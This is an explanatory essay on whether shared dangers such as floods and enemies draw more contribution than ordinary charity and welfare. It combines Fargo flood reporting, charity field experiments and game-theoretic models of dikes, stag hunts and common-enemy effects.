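# Do people contribute more against a large common threat than to ordinary charity and welfare?

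## What is being compared

A common threat is a danger that would harm all or most members of a group together, such as a flood, an epidemic or an invading army. Economists, psychologists and historians have long asked whether such a danger makes people contribute more than they ordinarily do through charity and taxes. A contribution here means anything a person gives up for a shared end, such as a donation, a night's work, a tax payment or a year of military service.

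The same person might avoid a charity collector in November and fill sandbags until 1 a.m. when the river rises in March, but the danger would be only one of several differences between the two situations. *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) reports that fewer households opened the door when a flyer on the doorknob had announced when a collector would call. In March 2009, as the Red River rose towards Fargo, North Dakota, Deborah Davy left the sandbagging hall at 1 a.m. only because someone told her to go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fargo makes a last push before flood crests*. These cases involve different people in different places, so they do not prove that one person would do both.

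### Four kinds of contribution

Contributing against a common threat can differ from giving to charity in what the contributor gets back. A person who gives to strangers gets nothing back except perhaps satisfaction, while one who fills sandbags for a dike that shields her own street protects herself as well as her neighbours. Someone who lends to the state, for example by buying a war bond, expects her money back with interest. She contributes only the better return she could have had elsewhere, plus the risk that the state defaults or that inflation erodes the repayment. Tax and compulsory service leave her no choice. The OECD, which compiles tax statistics for the richer countries, defines taxes as compulsory payments to government that are "unrequited", meaning that what a taxpayer gets is not normally in proportion to what she pays. The definition excludes compulsory loans, so a payment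 can be compulsory without being a tax.

"Charity" covers gifts, and "welfare" covers tax-funded state aid to people in need. Welfare is also partly insurance, since taxpayers may later claim it themselves. Neither term covers loans or payments for shared protection. Comparing a week of sandbagging with a year of charity and welfare therefore means comparing voluntary work on one's own defences with voluntary gifts to other people and compulsory taxes.

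Different kinds of contributor can work on the same dike. *North Dakota National Guard Soldiers, Airmen Work Side-by-Side with Civilian Volunteers* (Dodds, 2009) reports that Guard members made up about half of one sandbag chain in Fargo, and the rest were residents and out-of-towners. Concordia College, in neighbouring Moorhead, cancelled classes and told its students that it expected them to turn up at nine on a Sunday morning. A sociologist who worked there described the scene on the website The Society Pages. The flood was very unlikely to reach the sociologist's own home or campus, so the sociologist was an outside donor, someone who gives to people facing a danger that the giver does not face. A resident on the low streets was an exposed donor. The people protecting homes at Sioux Valley Dakota Nation in Manitoba in July 2026 were similarly mixed. *Sioux Valley rallies to protect homes*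 (Lambert, 2026) reports that they included volunteers, reassigned staff working long hours and a team from another community, Peguis First Nation.

The volunteers sometimes distinguished sharply between giving and taxes. "This is how houses get saved, not by the government spending money," one said, according to the sociologist's account. That was half true at best, since about 1,700 National Guard troops and 38 miles of temporary barriers also helped protect Fargo from the river.

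### What differs from one threat to another

Threats differ in how much people could lose. In 1997 the Red River destroyed more than 8,000 homes in Grand Forks, downstream of Fargo, and did an estimated $3.6 billion in damage, according to ENR's *Quick, Massive Response Saves North Dakota City*, an engineering magazine's account of the 2009 flood. Even a loss that large falls short of a total threat, which would take nearly everything its victims have, including their lives. The sociologist in Moorhead thought no lives were at risk in 2009 and was struck by how frightened people were anyway.

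Probability may matter even when the average loss is the same. A householder may react quite differently to a one-in-ten chance of losing a $200,000 house than to a certain loss of $20,000. In a real flood, the odds also change by the hour. During one flood in Fargo, the forecast crest rose to 43 feet, the height of the city's main dike.

Threats also differ in how soon they will arrive. Fargo raised almost its entire levee system in about seven days in 2009. A permanent $161 million upgrade, planned after the 1997 flood, had stalled because of a lack of money and local opposition. The two efforts differed in kind as well as timing, since the week's work was largely emergency labour, much of it voluntary, and the upgrade needed public money. The contrast therefore doesn't show that people contribute only when a flood is imminent. Fargo's mayor, Dennis Walaker, said the upgrade was also delayed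 because the city had narrowly held the river back in 1997 and so lost the competition for funds to Grand Forks, which had flooded. Grand Forks got a $417 million programme. Federal and state taxpayers covered 65% of it, or about $271 million, and most of that money came from people whom the Red River would never flood.

The number of people who share a danger can raise or lower contributions. A larger group has more potential contributors and perhaps more fellow feeling, but each person's contribution makes less difference, as the arithmetic below shows.

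It also matters whether contributions can avert the harm. Barclay and Benard (2020), in *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation*, point out that helping is worthwhile when it lets the group overcome a threat, but not when the threat is absent or inevitable. For example, sandbags can stop a flood, but nothing people do in the week before an earthquake will stop it. Having something to do may also be a relief. Joel Davy, Deborah's husband, who bagged sand until he was hoarse, explained, "You're trying to beat it."

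The last feature is private escape, a way for one person to avoid the harm without helping the group. *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) describes a coastal village where people can build one dam round the village or, if they are rich enough, a dam round their own house. In an experiment based on this idea, groups of four, with an average of 90 units each, had to raise 180 units between them for a public solution. Anyone protected by neither a public nor a private solution lost all the units they had kept. When no private solution was available, 78% of the groups paid for the public one. When a private solution cost 45 units, none of the groups with equal resources did, and 93% of their members bought private solutions. At that price, four private solutions cost the same 180 units as the public one, so acting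 alone wasted nothing and removed the risk that the others would not pay. The steady fall in cooperation as the private price came down from 75 is stronger evidence, because at prices above 45 private solutions still cost the group more than the public one.

In practice, people often escape only part of a threat. Thousands left Fargo before the flood crested, which protected them but not their houses.

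Real cases differ on nearly all of these features at once, as a river flood, a famine abroad and long-standing poverty at home show when seen from the position of a comfortable person who might contribute:

| | River flood at home | Famine abroad | Chronic poverty at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of own loss | House and belongings | None | Usually none |
| Probability | Uncertain, with a forecast | Certain for the victims, nil for the contributor | Certain for the poor, low for the contributor |
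| Nearness in time | Days | Already under way | No date; always there |
| Who shares it | Everyone on low ground | No one among the outside donors | People on insecure incomes |
| Can contributions avert it? | Yes, if the dike is high enough in time | In part, person by person | In part, and the need returns |
| Private escape | Leaving saves the person but not the house | Not needed | Savings or a secure job |
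| Usual contribution | Shared protection, plus gifts and service | Gifts, and tax through foreign aid | Tax, plus gifts |

If more people help with flood defence than with famine relief, the reason could be that their own houses are at risk, that there is a fixed deadline, or that their neighbours can see who is missing. The raw comparison cannot separate these explanations. Effectiveness is a less likely explanation, because a gift to famine relief can feed somebody however little other people give, whereas a sandbag is wasted if the dike ends up too low or would have held without it.

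### Forty coins

Game theory offers a way to change one factor at a time. It starts with public goods, which everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped pay for them. A flood wall, for example, also protects the houses of people who paid nothing towards it. Private firms can supply public goods too, such as lighthouses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains. Free-riding means enjoying a good while leaving its cost to others, and it isn't limited to public goods. Tax-funded health care is not strictly a public good, because a clinic can turn people away, but a tax evader who uses the clinic is still a free-rider, as the encyclopedia's *The Free Rider Problem* notes.

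Four players have 10 coins each. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to put the coins into a common pot or keep them. An experimenter doubles the pot and shares it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing. If everyone gives, the pot of 40 becomes 80 and each player ends with 20, compared with 10 if everyone keeps their coins. But each coin a player gives becomes two coins split four ways, so she gets only half a coin back. Whatever the others do, a player who gives all ten coins ends up five coins worse off than if she had kept them.

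That makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which not contributing is best for each player whatever the others do, though all would gain if all contributed. Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, states that if a contribution costs the giver *c* and is worth *b* in total to a group of *N* people, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *b/N* < *c* < *b*. For one coin in a pot that is doubled and shared among four players, this is ½ < 1 < 2. If the experimenter had multiplied the pot by five, each coin would have returned 1¼ coins to its giver, and even a wholly selfish player would have given everything.

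Two small changes to the rules produce different games. In one, the experimenter doubles the pot only if it holds at least 30 coins, and otherwise the coins in it are lost. In the other, the pot must hold all 40. The table shows how many coins a player ends up with in each case, first if she gives her ten coins and then if she keeps them.

| Others who give all their coins | Ordinary pot: give / keep | 30 coins needed: give / keep | 40 coins needed: give / keep |
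|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 20 / 25 | 20 / 25 | 20 / 10 |
| Two | 15 / 20 | 15 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| One | 10 / 15 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| None | 5 / 10 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 |

With 30 coins needed, the pot is a threshold public good, which a group gets only if total contributions reach a set amount. A player now does better by giving only when her contribution is pivotal, meaning that exactly two others give and her ten coins complete the sum. If three others give, she would rather keep her coins, and if fewer than two give, her coins would be wasted. Barclay and Benard describe threats to groups in much the same way. Each member is better off helping if the help saves the group, but would still prefer that somebody else did it.

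The pot that needs all 40 coins is a stag hunt, in which contributing is best if the others contribute and worst if they do not. It resembles a weakest-link good, whose level equals the smallest contribution. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer together or a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) values the hare at 3, a share of the deer at 4 and a failed deer hunt at 0, and points out that a hunter who thinks his partner is as likely to desert as to stay will go for the hare. Players have no reason to cheat if they expect the others to give, so they only need to trust each other, but the trust required grows quickly with the number of players. In the 40-coin game, a player gains on average by giving only if the chance that all three others give is above 50% (20 times that chance must exceed 10). If the others decide independently, she must think each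 is about 79% likely to give. With a thousand players and the same payoffs, the figure is above 99.9%.

In 1739 David Hume described two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow, each knowing that if he fails in his part, the project ends. He thought a thousand people could not manage it. Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt in which the group has grown too large for people to trust each other to cooperate. The Stanford entry on free-riding treats it as a free-rider problem, and Hume's text supports that reading too, since he says that each of the thousand looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. A promise or a visible crowd may be enough to persuade people to contribute against a common threat if they hold back out of distrust, but it will not be enough if they hold back because their part makes no difference.

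To know which game a flood resembles, we need to know what turns one game into another. Skyrms returned to that question in *Evolution and the Social Contract* (2009), using the example of two men in a rowing boat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man rowing alone goes in circles, and they are in a stag hunt. If each has a pair of oars and a hot dinner waits across the lake, each will row even if the other does not. Without the dinner, the prize for crossing is smaller and the game changes, because each man would rather let the other do the work.

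By this reckoning, the Fargo volunteers look closer to the men without a dinner, even though their homes were at stake. The defences needed more than 2 million sandbags, and more than 10,000 people turned out on a single day. If 10,000 people had filled 2 million bags, each would have handled 200, or one ten-thousandth of the total. Suppose that the dikes protected 8,000 houses worth $200,000 each, and that every bag cut the risk equally, from certain loss down to none. One person's 200 bags would then be worth $160,000 to the town and $20 to her own household. If she puts the burden of a hard day's work in freezing weather at $150, Bergstrom's condition holds easily (20 < 150 < 160,000), and a selfish resident would stay at home. This result depends heavily on the assumption that every bag counts equally. Dikes fail at their lowest point, so a person placing the last few bags there may well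 determine whether the dike holds.

There are three main views of how a common threat affects this calculation. The first is that it makes contributing more worthwhile because each person's effort becomes more critical to the outcome. De Jaegher (2021), in *Common-Enemy Effects*, attributes this view to one strand of game theory. The second is that danger makes people more willing to help, however it affects the payoffs. Its supporters can cite *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation* (Lojowska and colleagues, 2022), which found less free-riding in groups of three when the members faced the threat of electric shocks. The third is that free-riding persists because each person in a large group still has little influence over whether the threat strikes. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012), in *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, derive this result for threats that come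 from nature rather than from an intelligent enemy.

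## Why people hold back from ordinary charity and welfare

Most people give some money away in an ordinary year, but only a small part of their income. According to the Charities Aid Foundation's *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (2026), 61% of people worldwide donated in 2025, down from 64% the year before. The foundation, a British charity, surveyed more than 60,000 people in 105 countries and counted religious gifts and money handed directly to people in need as well as donations to charities. People gave 1% of their income on average, ranging from 1.6% in Africa to 0.6% in Europe.

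Records for the United States go back further. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Stubborn 2% Giving Rate* (2013) puts charitable giving at 2.1% of GDP in 1971. The share has stayed between 1.9% and 2.3% since 2009 and was 2.0% in 2025, according to Foundation Source, a firm that works with philanthropists. Researchers at Indiana University estimate that giving reached $617.20 billion in 2025, 3.0% more than in 2024 after inflation (Giving USA, *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*, 2026).

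In the late 1980s and early 1990s, a coalition of charities and foundations ran a national advertising campaign called Give Five, which urged Americans to donate 5% of their gross income when they were giving about 2%. A former vice president of the coalition told the Chronicle that he never saw "any real measurable, strong increase". Uchida (2026), in *Key takeaways from Giving USA on 2025 philanthropy trends*, reports that individuals gave 1.7% of their disposable income in 2025, down from 2.4% in 2000 and 2005. Foundations have made up much of the difference.

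American charitable giving reached 2.3% of GDP in 2021, its highest share in 40 years, when Americans responded to Covid with a burst of gifts to social services, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026). The common threat may have raised giving, but share prices also rose steeply that year, and giving tends to follow them. Some of the Covid gifts may also have replaced gifts to other causes.

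The 2% figure overstates what Americans voluntarily give to people in need. Religious organisations received 23% of the 2025 total, and human services, which include food banks and shelters, received about $100 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. People also give time and blood. Gallup's *Volunteerism Has Recovered From Pandemic Low*, a December 2025 poll, found that 63% of US adults said they had volunteered in the past year and 17% said they had given blood. Self-reports like these need some caution. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked people near Chicago how much they had given in response to postal appeals over a year, the average answer was $1,012. Capping each answer at $1,000 lowered the average to $115, because a few people had reported very large sums.

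### Avoiding the collector

Some charitable donations come from people who would rather not have been asked. In a door-to-door experiment near Chicago in 2008, collectors visited 7,668 households to raise money for either a local children's hospital or a hurricane research centre in another state. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers included a box to tick if the household did not want to be disturbed.

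Flyers warning of a fundraiser's visit made households less likely to open the door, whereas people who enjoyed giving should have been more likely to. Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. A plain flyer cut that share by about a tenth, and a flyer with an opt-out box cut it by about a quarter. The plain flyer hardly changed the number of gifts, but the flyer with the box reduced it by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the research centre, and almost all of the drop was in gifts of $10 or less. People who wanted to give but had to be out could have posted a cheque, but only one of the 7,668 households gave by mail or online.

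The fall in giving is less certain than the fall in door-opening. In the raw figures, households with the box gave to the hospital slightly more often (7.9% against 6.8%). They gave less often only after the economists adjusted for which collector called, and where and when. Even then, the fall for the hospital alone could be chance, and the result is clear only when the two charities are combined. DellaVigna and colleagues also fitted a model of donors' motives. It implies that 75% of the households cared nothing for the charity at their door, that refusing the collector in person felt as bad as losing $3.80 (hospital) or $1.40 (research centre), and that half of those who gave would have preferred to miss the visit.

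Some people avoid giving to charity by avoiding the request. *Avoiding the Ask* (Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman, 2017) reports an experiment in which Salvation Army bell-ringers stood at one or both main doors of a supermarket in suburban Boston for four days before Christmas in 2009. The ringers either stayed silent or tried to catch each shopper's eye and said "please give today". With a ringer at one door, the spoken request raised the number of givers by 55% and the money collected by 69%. It also drove away between a quarter and a third of the people who would have used that door, whereas silent ringing drove away very few. Takings for a 92-minute block ranged from about $30 with one silent ringer to about $91 with two who spoke, so similar shoppers gave three times as much when the ringers were harder to walk past.

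Most of those who changed doors would probably not have given anyway. They walked about 70 feet further to avoid the discomfort of saying no. One flaw in the experiment, which the economists report, is that shoppers could also enter through a recycling area round the corner, where nobody counted them. The team inferred their number from the drop in traffic at the main doors. A later count with no bell-ringers found steady traffic at all the doors, which makes the inference more believable.

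*Fair Weather Avoidance* (Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues, 2014) repeated the test in Anchorage, Alaska, with a little-known kidney charity that sold $1 pins. On three days of normal weather, the share of shoppers using one door rose from 48.8% to 53.8% when a collector stood at the other. Roughly one in ten of those who would have met him therefore avoided him, a much smaller effect than in Boston. On the fourth day, when the temperature was zero Fahrenheit, nobody seemed to avoid him, but he worked for only one hour, so this is only weak evidence about cold weather.

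Economists disagree about why people avoid requests to give. DellaVigna and colleagues treat a request as social pressure, which is unpleasant only while the collector is standing there. Andreoni and colleagues think a request stirs empathy, and that people who know they are easily moved avoid it to control their spending, as a dieter avoids chocolate cake. They concede that the pressure model could also explain their results. If people give because of social pressure, they should contribute more against a common threat when neighbours can see who is missing, and the danger should have little effect when nobody is watching. If they give out of empathy, the sight of frightened neighbours could be enough, and people cannot easily avoid that sight during a flood.

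### Doubts that serve as excuses

People who refuse to give often say that the gift might be wasted. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, tested whether this is their real reason. She had people choose between payments to themselves and to a charity, some certain and some dependent on chance. When both options benefited the charity, people treated a risky donation much as they treated risk with their own money. When the alternative was a sure sum for themselves, the same risk to the charity put them off more, so they seem to have used it as a reason to keep the money. Other researchers repeated the experiment and found the same effect, but smaller. They did not find that people also play down a risk to their own payment to avoid donating.

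Exley's result makes it hard to take survey answers at face value. Focaldata, a British polling company, found that high executive salaries and running costs at charities were among the objections people chose most often. Some people surely believe these objections, but others may be looking for a reason not to give. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, suggests that people may seek out or avoid information about a charity's performance to find such a reason.

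One in five people in Britain say they cannot afford to give (Charities Aid Foundation, *UK Giving 2026*, 2026), and for many that is no doubt true. But poverty does not explain differences between countries. People in low-income countries give 1.45% of their income on average, while people in high-income countries give 0.7% (Charities Aid Foundation, *people in wealthy countries donate significantly less than low-income countries*, 2025). Part of that gap may exist because families in poor countries directly help people whom a rich country would support through taxes.

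### Warm glow and crowding out

One reason people give, even though each gift makes so little difference, is the pleasure of giving, which economists call warm glow. In James Andreoni's theory of warm glow, published in articles in 1989 and 1990, donors care both about the good a charity does and about having contributed to it themselves. The two motives lead to very different predictions about what happens when the state also funds the cause.

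Suppose a woman gives $100 a year to a homeless shelter, and the government then taxes her $30 and passes the money to the shelter. If she cares only about how much money she has left and how much the shelter receives, a dollar of tax is the same to her as a dollar given. She therefore cuts her gift to $70, which leaves both her and the shelter with as much as before. When public spending displaces private gifts in this way, economists call it crowding out. If every taxpayer were a donor like her, the shelter would gain nothing from the government's money.

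Suppose instead that she cares only about what she has left and the size of her own gift. In the simplest version of the model, she maximises log(*w* − *t* − *g*) + *a* log(*g*), where *a* measures how much she enjoys giving, and she always gives the same fraction of her after-tax income. If that fraction is 2%, the $30 tax lowers her gift by 60 cents, and the shelter gains $29.40. Andreoni's donors have both motives, so in his theory crowding out is between 60 cents and $30.

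The Chicago estimates point towards warm glow, because the model predicts almost no gifts above $50, even from households that cared about the charity. Someone who cared about the hospital's total income would have no reason to stop at $50, since the sixtieth dollar buys as much medicine as the first. Religious giving also limits crowding out in the United States, because the government does not fund churches, so their donors have no reason to cut back.

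People who give for the pleasure of giving, known as warm glow, will not stop because others are already giving, but they will not necessarily give ten times as much when a danger is ten times as great. People who care about the outcome would respond to the size of the danger, but would leave the job to the state once it took it on.

### Paying for welfare

Taxpayers cannot avoid paying for welfare as they might avoid a charity collector, so their reluctance shows in how they vote and what they tell pollsters. Their support for a benefit depends heavily on who they think will receive it. In 2000 the sociologist Wim van Oorschot, who studied Dutch opinion, described five things people consider when they judge whether someone deserves help: whether the person could have avoided the need, how great it is, whether the person belongs to "us", whether they seem grateful, and whether they have contributed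 in the past or may in future. A widow who paid taxes for thirty years does well on all five, while a young man believed to have turned down work does badly, largely regardless of whether he did.

Distance affects charity similarly. In the Chicago experiment, 7% of households that received no flyer gave to the local hospital and 5% gave to the out-of-state centre, although the centre's research was also less familiar and less appealing. The Charities Aid Foundation's *Donor Insights* reports that people give 1.7% of their income in countries where more than four in five feel they belong to their local community, and 0.6% in countries where fewer than half do. The countries in the first group are all African or Asian, while the second group includes eleven European ones, so religion, income and the size of the welfare state could all explain the difference.

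The value of welfare as insurance depends on how secure a taxpayer's own income is. Suppose a woman earns $40,000 and has a 5% chance each year of losing her job, which would leave her with $5,000 from savings and relatives. A state benefit would add $15,000. If everyone faces the same odds, 95 workers pay for every five claimants, and the tax comes to $789 each. If a given percentage change in income matters equally to her whether she is rich or poor, she would pay up to about $2,800 a year for this cover. The scheme is therefore well worth its cost to her even if she does not care about anybody else.

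Her neighbour earns the same but has only a one in 200 chance of losing his job, so by the same reasoning the cover is worth about $280 a year to him. He will see the $789 as a gift to other people and may start to ask whether they deserve it. If an economic slump or an epidemic endangered his job as much as hers, he would have the same reasons as she does to support the scheme. This may be part of why welfare has tended to grow with taxes during major wars.

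Unlike charity, insurance is limited by how many people claim at the same time. The scheme is cheap because only five people in a hundred claim in the same year. If half of all workers lost their jobs at once, each of the others would have to pay $15,000. A large common threat therefore makes people want cover more but leaves the pool less able to provide it. Nobody would be left to pay claims after a total threat, so cover is useless against it and only spending on prevention helps.

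### Refusals that danger could change

The reasons for holding back differ in how far a common threat would weaken them.

| Reason for refusing | What a common threat could change | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| "I get nothing out of it" | An exposed donor now has a home or a life to protect | An outside donor still gets only warm glow |
| "It won't work" | People can see a dike rising | Nobody knows whether the dike will hold, and doubt is a ready excuse |
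| "Others will pay" | Richer people may not be enough if the job needs everyone | In a large group, one person's part is still tiny |
| "They are far away, or it is their own fault" | The recipients are neighbours, and the contributor is one of them | People can blame some victims, such as those who built on the flood plain |
| "The need never ends" | A flood has a crest and a date | A slow threat, such as a warming climate, has neither |
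| "I can't afford it" | Savings are worth less to someone who may lose everything | Danger often costs people their wages first |

People may hold back from ordinary charity partly because the need never ends. Andreoni and colleagues point out that people cannot give at every opportunity, even if they might wish to. A person who refuses a charity bell-ringer may be protecting her budget from future requests. She has less reason to refuse when a threat has a known end, because she can give heavily for a week and then go back to refusing. If this is right, a short emergency should bring in more donations than a long one, even when the harm is the same.

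A large common threat could either reduce or increase blame. A flood looks like bad luck, so people have much less reason to call its victims undeserving. An epidemic can give people someone new to blame, such as those who refuse a vaccine, and people who follow the rules may resent paying for the care of those who don't.

Expecting others to pay is probably the hardest habit to change. *As America Nears 250, Giving USA 2026 Highlights Changing Giving Trends* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by Give.org, a charity monitor, in which 59% of people with household incomes above $70,000 who had stopped giving agreed that others with much more money should give instead of them. A resident of a threatened city can likewise reason that the thousands already filling sandbags should do the work instead.

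## The view that a common threat makes contributing pay

If a dike won't hold without one resident's help, she will lose her house by staying at home, so even a wholly selfish person would do better to help with the sandbags. Some economists and biologists think this explains much of the common-enemy effect, the rise in cooperation within a group that faces a shared opponent or danger. In their view, people under threat may care about their neighbours no more than before, but they have more to lose by staying at home.

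### The island ringed by dikes

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia. Each resident owns a piece of the coast and decides how high a dike to build there. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everybody. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a post on an economics blog, gives an example with four residents, in which Andy's high dike protects nobody, including Andy, if Carl builds a low one.

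Hirshleifer compared this weakest-link rule with two others. Under the sum rule, contributions add up. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several people search for a lost child and one of them finds her. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote the weakest-link rule as *X* = min(*x*), where the *x*'s are individual contributions and *X* is what everyone gets. He also allowed for rules in between, which rank contributions from smallest to largest and give each a weight. The sum rule gives every contribution a weight of 1, while the weakest-link rule gives 1 to the smallest and 0 to the rest.

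The incentive to free-ride differs under the three rules. Suppose the four islanders each plan to contribute 3 units of work, and Andy considers cutting his contribution to 2, which would save him a third of his work. Under the sum rule, the total would fall from 12 to 11, so he would lose a twelfth of the protection. Under the weakest-link rule, protection would fall from 3 to 2, so he would lose a third of it. Under the best-shot rule, he would lose nothing, because the highest contribution would still be 3. Hirshleifer therefore expected free-riding to be mildest under the weakest-link rule and worst under the best-shot rule.

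Even under the weakest-link rule, people may build too little. If one islander wants a dike 4 metres high and another is content with 2 metres, both build to 2, because the first gains nothing by building higher than her neighbour. The best height for the two together is between 2 and 4 metres.

Hirshleifer thought that disasters come close to the weakest-link rule, since a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. He argued that this explains why disasters seem to bring out so much unselfish behaviour. Other economists have added examples, including an army's front line, a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest ship and a line of people passing bricks by hand. The sandbag chains in Fargo worked like the line of bricks, because a chain can move only as fast as its slowest person.

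Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules in the laboratory. The results strongly matched the predictions when players moved one after the other, but players who chose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices, got only part of the way to the best outcome. This difference makes sense under the weakest-link rule, because a player who moves first can contribute expecting the second to match her, while players who choose at the same time have to trust each other to contribute.

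Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, two economists and a psychologist, say that two-player games have confirmed the prediction. These games are a favourable test because each player has only one other person to trust. The 2012 blog post reports that across many experiments people usually end up with low dikes, but a review that De Jaegher and Hoyer cite calls such failures common but "by no means ubiquitous".

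Rivalry between groups seems to help. Sheremeta (2011), in *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups*, had groups of three compete for a prize that one member valued more than the other two. There was almost no free-riding under the weakest-link rule. Under the best-shot rule, the two weaker members left most of the effort to the strong one.

### A storm and an enemy

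On Anarchia the sea threatens every stretch of dike at once, but many threats strike in one place. De Jaegher and Hoyer asked whether it matters if that place is random or chosen by an enemy.

In their model, two neighbours share a resource worth, say, 10 to each of them. Each can defend one side of it at a cost of 6. A single attack then hits one side. The resource survives if that side is defended, and otherwise both neighbours lose all of it. The economists give the example of countries on the same coast, where a flood that enters one may reach the others.

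A natural threat, such as a storm, is equally likely to hit either side, so defending one side raises the chance of survival by 50 percentage points. That is worth 5 to the neighbour who defends it but costs her 6, so she loses 1 whatever the other neighbour does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with nothing although each would have had 4 if both had defended.

An enemy, by contrast, looks first and then attacks an undefended side, so one neighbour's defence is useless by itself. If the other neighbour defends, defending gains 4 and not defending gains 0, but if he doesn't, defending loses 6. This is a stag hunt, and defending is better on average if the chance that the other neighbour defends is above 60%.

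The table shows what one neighbour ends up with, first if she defends and then if she does not. In the last two columns, the shared resource is worth 14 instead of 10.

| The other neighbour | Storm, value 10: defend / don't | Enemy, value 10: defend / don't | Storm, value 14: defend / don't | Enemy, value 14: defend / don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defends | 4 / 5 | 4 / 0 | 8 / 7 | 8 / 0 |
| Does not defend | −1 / 0 | −6 / 0 | 1 / 0 | −6 / 0 |

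At a value of 10, the defenders may be better off facing an enemy who hunts for weak points than a storm, because the enemy punishes anyone who shirks and so gives each of them a reason to defend. De Jaegher and Hoyer point out that the enemy would do better by striking at random, because then nobody would bother to defend. But a promise to strike at random is hard to believe once the enemy has seen a gap. They suggest that an attacker could solve this problem by hiring someone to strike at random, which might be one reason for random terrorist attacks. According to De Jaegher and Hoyer (2014), in *Collective action and the common enemy effect*, an enemy changes people's behaviour only if people set up their defences visibly beforehand and the enemy cannot commit to striking at random.

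When the value is 14, half of it is 7, which is more than the cost of 6. Each neighbour now defends against a storm even if the other does nothing, so the higher stakes have removed the free-riding. Replacing the storm with an enemy can only make matters worse, since two neighbours who distrust each other may still both leave their sides open. De Jaegher and Hoyer illustrate this with fire alarms in a row of houses. If alarms are cheap and fires are accidental, a householder may benefit from installing one even if nobody else does. If an arsonist is choosing houses without alarms, her alarm is useless unless the others install them too.

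When strikes are random, higher stakes alone prevent free-riding only in small groups. With *n* people, a random strike hits any one person's side with probability 1/*n*, so defending is in her interest only if the value *V* of the resource to her is more than *n* times the cost *C* (*V* > *nC*). At a cost of 6, two people need a value above 12, ten people need one above 60 and a thousand people need one above 6,000. For the $200,000 houses and $150 days of work in the Fargo example, the limit is 1,333 households, far fewer than the 8,000 there. Against an enemy who finds every gap, defending is in each person's interest at any group size, but only if she expects everyone else to defend.

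In the model, a threat can also make people defend too much. Suppose part of what each neighbour has at stake is private, so an attack on one neighbour leaves the other's private part intact. With a total value of 10 and a cost of 6, as before, both neighbours are worse off defending against an enemy than if neither defended, provided less than a fifth of the value is shared. Neither dares to stop, because the enemy would then attack her. Burglar alarms can have the same effect, because an alarm on one house sends burglars next door, until every house has an alarm that nobody would have bought if burglars chose at random.

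### Why a government might keep quiet

Because a storm and an enemy differ in this way, even a government that wants only what is good for people has a reason to mislead them. Suppose the two neighbours share a resource worth 10 and cannot tell which kind of threat they face. If both defend, each ends up with 4. If one stops defending, she gets 0 against an enemy and 5 on average against a storm. She therefore keeps defending as long as she thinks the chance of a storm is below 80%.

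In De Jaegher and Hoyer's model, a government that knows a storm is coming would harm its citizens by telling them, because both neighbours would stop defending and be left with nothing. If people believed its announcements, it would therefore always announce an enemy, even when a storm was coming. People who understand this learn nothing from the announcements, so they go on judging the threat by the odds and may go on defending. Political scientists have long suspected governments of seeking foreign enemies to unite their citizens, and the model shows how this could work without stirring patriotic feeling.

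The advantage disappears when the odds or the stakes change. If people think the chance of a storm is above 80%, they won't defend even when the enemy is real, and the government then needs hard evidence to convince them. If the resource is worth 14, the government would rather hide an enemy than a storm, because people would defend against the storm anyway. The model also covers only one episode, but if an invented enemy never appears, fewer people may believe the government next time.

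### Growing adversity

Biologists had a similar idea earlier. *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs* traces it to Peter Kropotkin, the Russian anarchist who wrote *Mutual Aid*. Biologists call it by-product mutualism, in which each animal acts in its own interest and others benefit as a side effect. Mesterton-Gibbons, who works on the mathematics of animal behaviour, contrasts it with reciprocity, in which animals keep score of favours. A lion that helps defend its pride may be doing either, and an observer can easily mistake one for the other.

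In 1992 he and Lee Dugatkin worked out how a harsher environment could change the game, in an argument that De Jaegher and Hoyer summarise. It compares what an animal gains by helping when its partner also helps with what it gains by helping alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, helping leaves the animal worse off in both cases. As conditions worsen, helping first becomes worthwhile when the partner also helps, which makes the game a stag hunt. If conditions worsen further, helping alone becomes worthwhile too, and cooperation no longer depends on trust.

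Suppose a storm threatens something two people share. Together they can save all of it, and one alone can save 30%. Each gives up 6 by helping. If the thing is worth 8 to each, joining a partner saves another 70%, or 5.6, which is less than the 6 given up. If it is worth 10, joining a partner saves 7 but starting alone saves only 3, so each gains by helping only if the other helps, as in a stag hunt. If it is worth 21, starting alone saves 6.3, so each will help whatever the other does.

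Mesterton-Gibbons and Dugatkin treated bad weather and predators alike, whereas De Jaegher and Hoyer predict cooperation against an enemy but free-riding against a storm unless defending takes little enough effort. Much of the disagreement comes from an assumption about how efforts combine. In the storm columns of the table, defending is worth the same whether or not the neighbour defends, so the game never becomes a stag hunt. In the 30% example, the second helper achieves more than the first. A natural threat can therefore produce a stag hunt if people's efforts reinforce each other, as they do when two people lift a beam that neither could lift alone.

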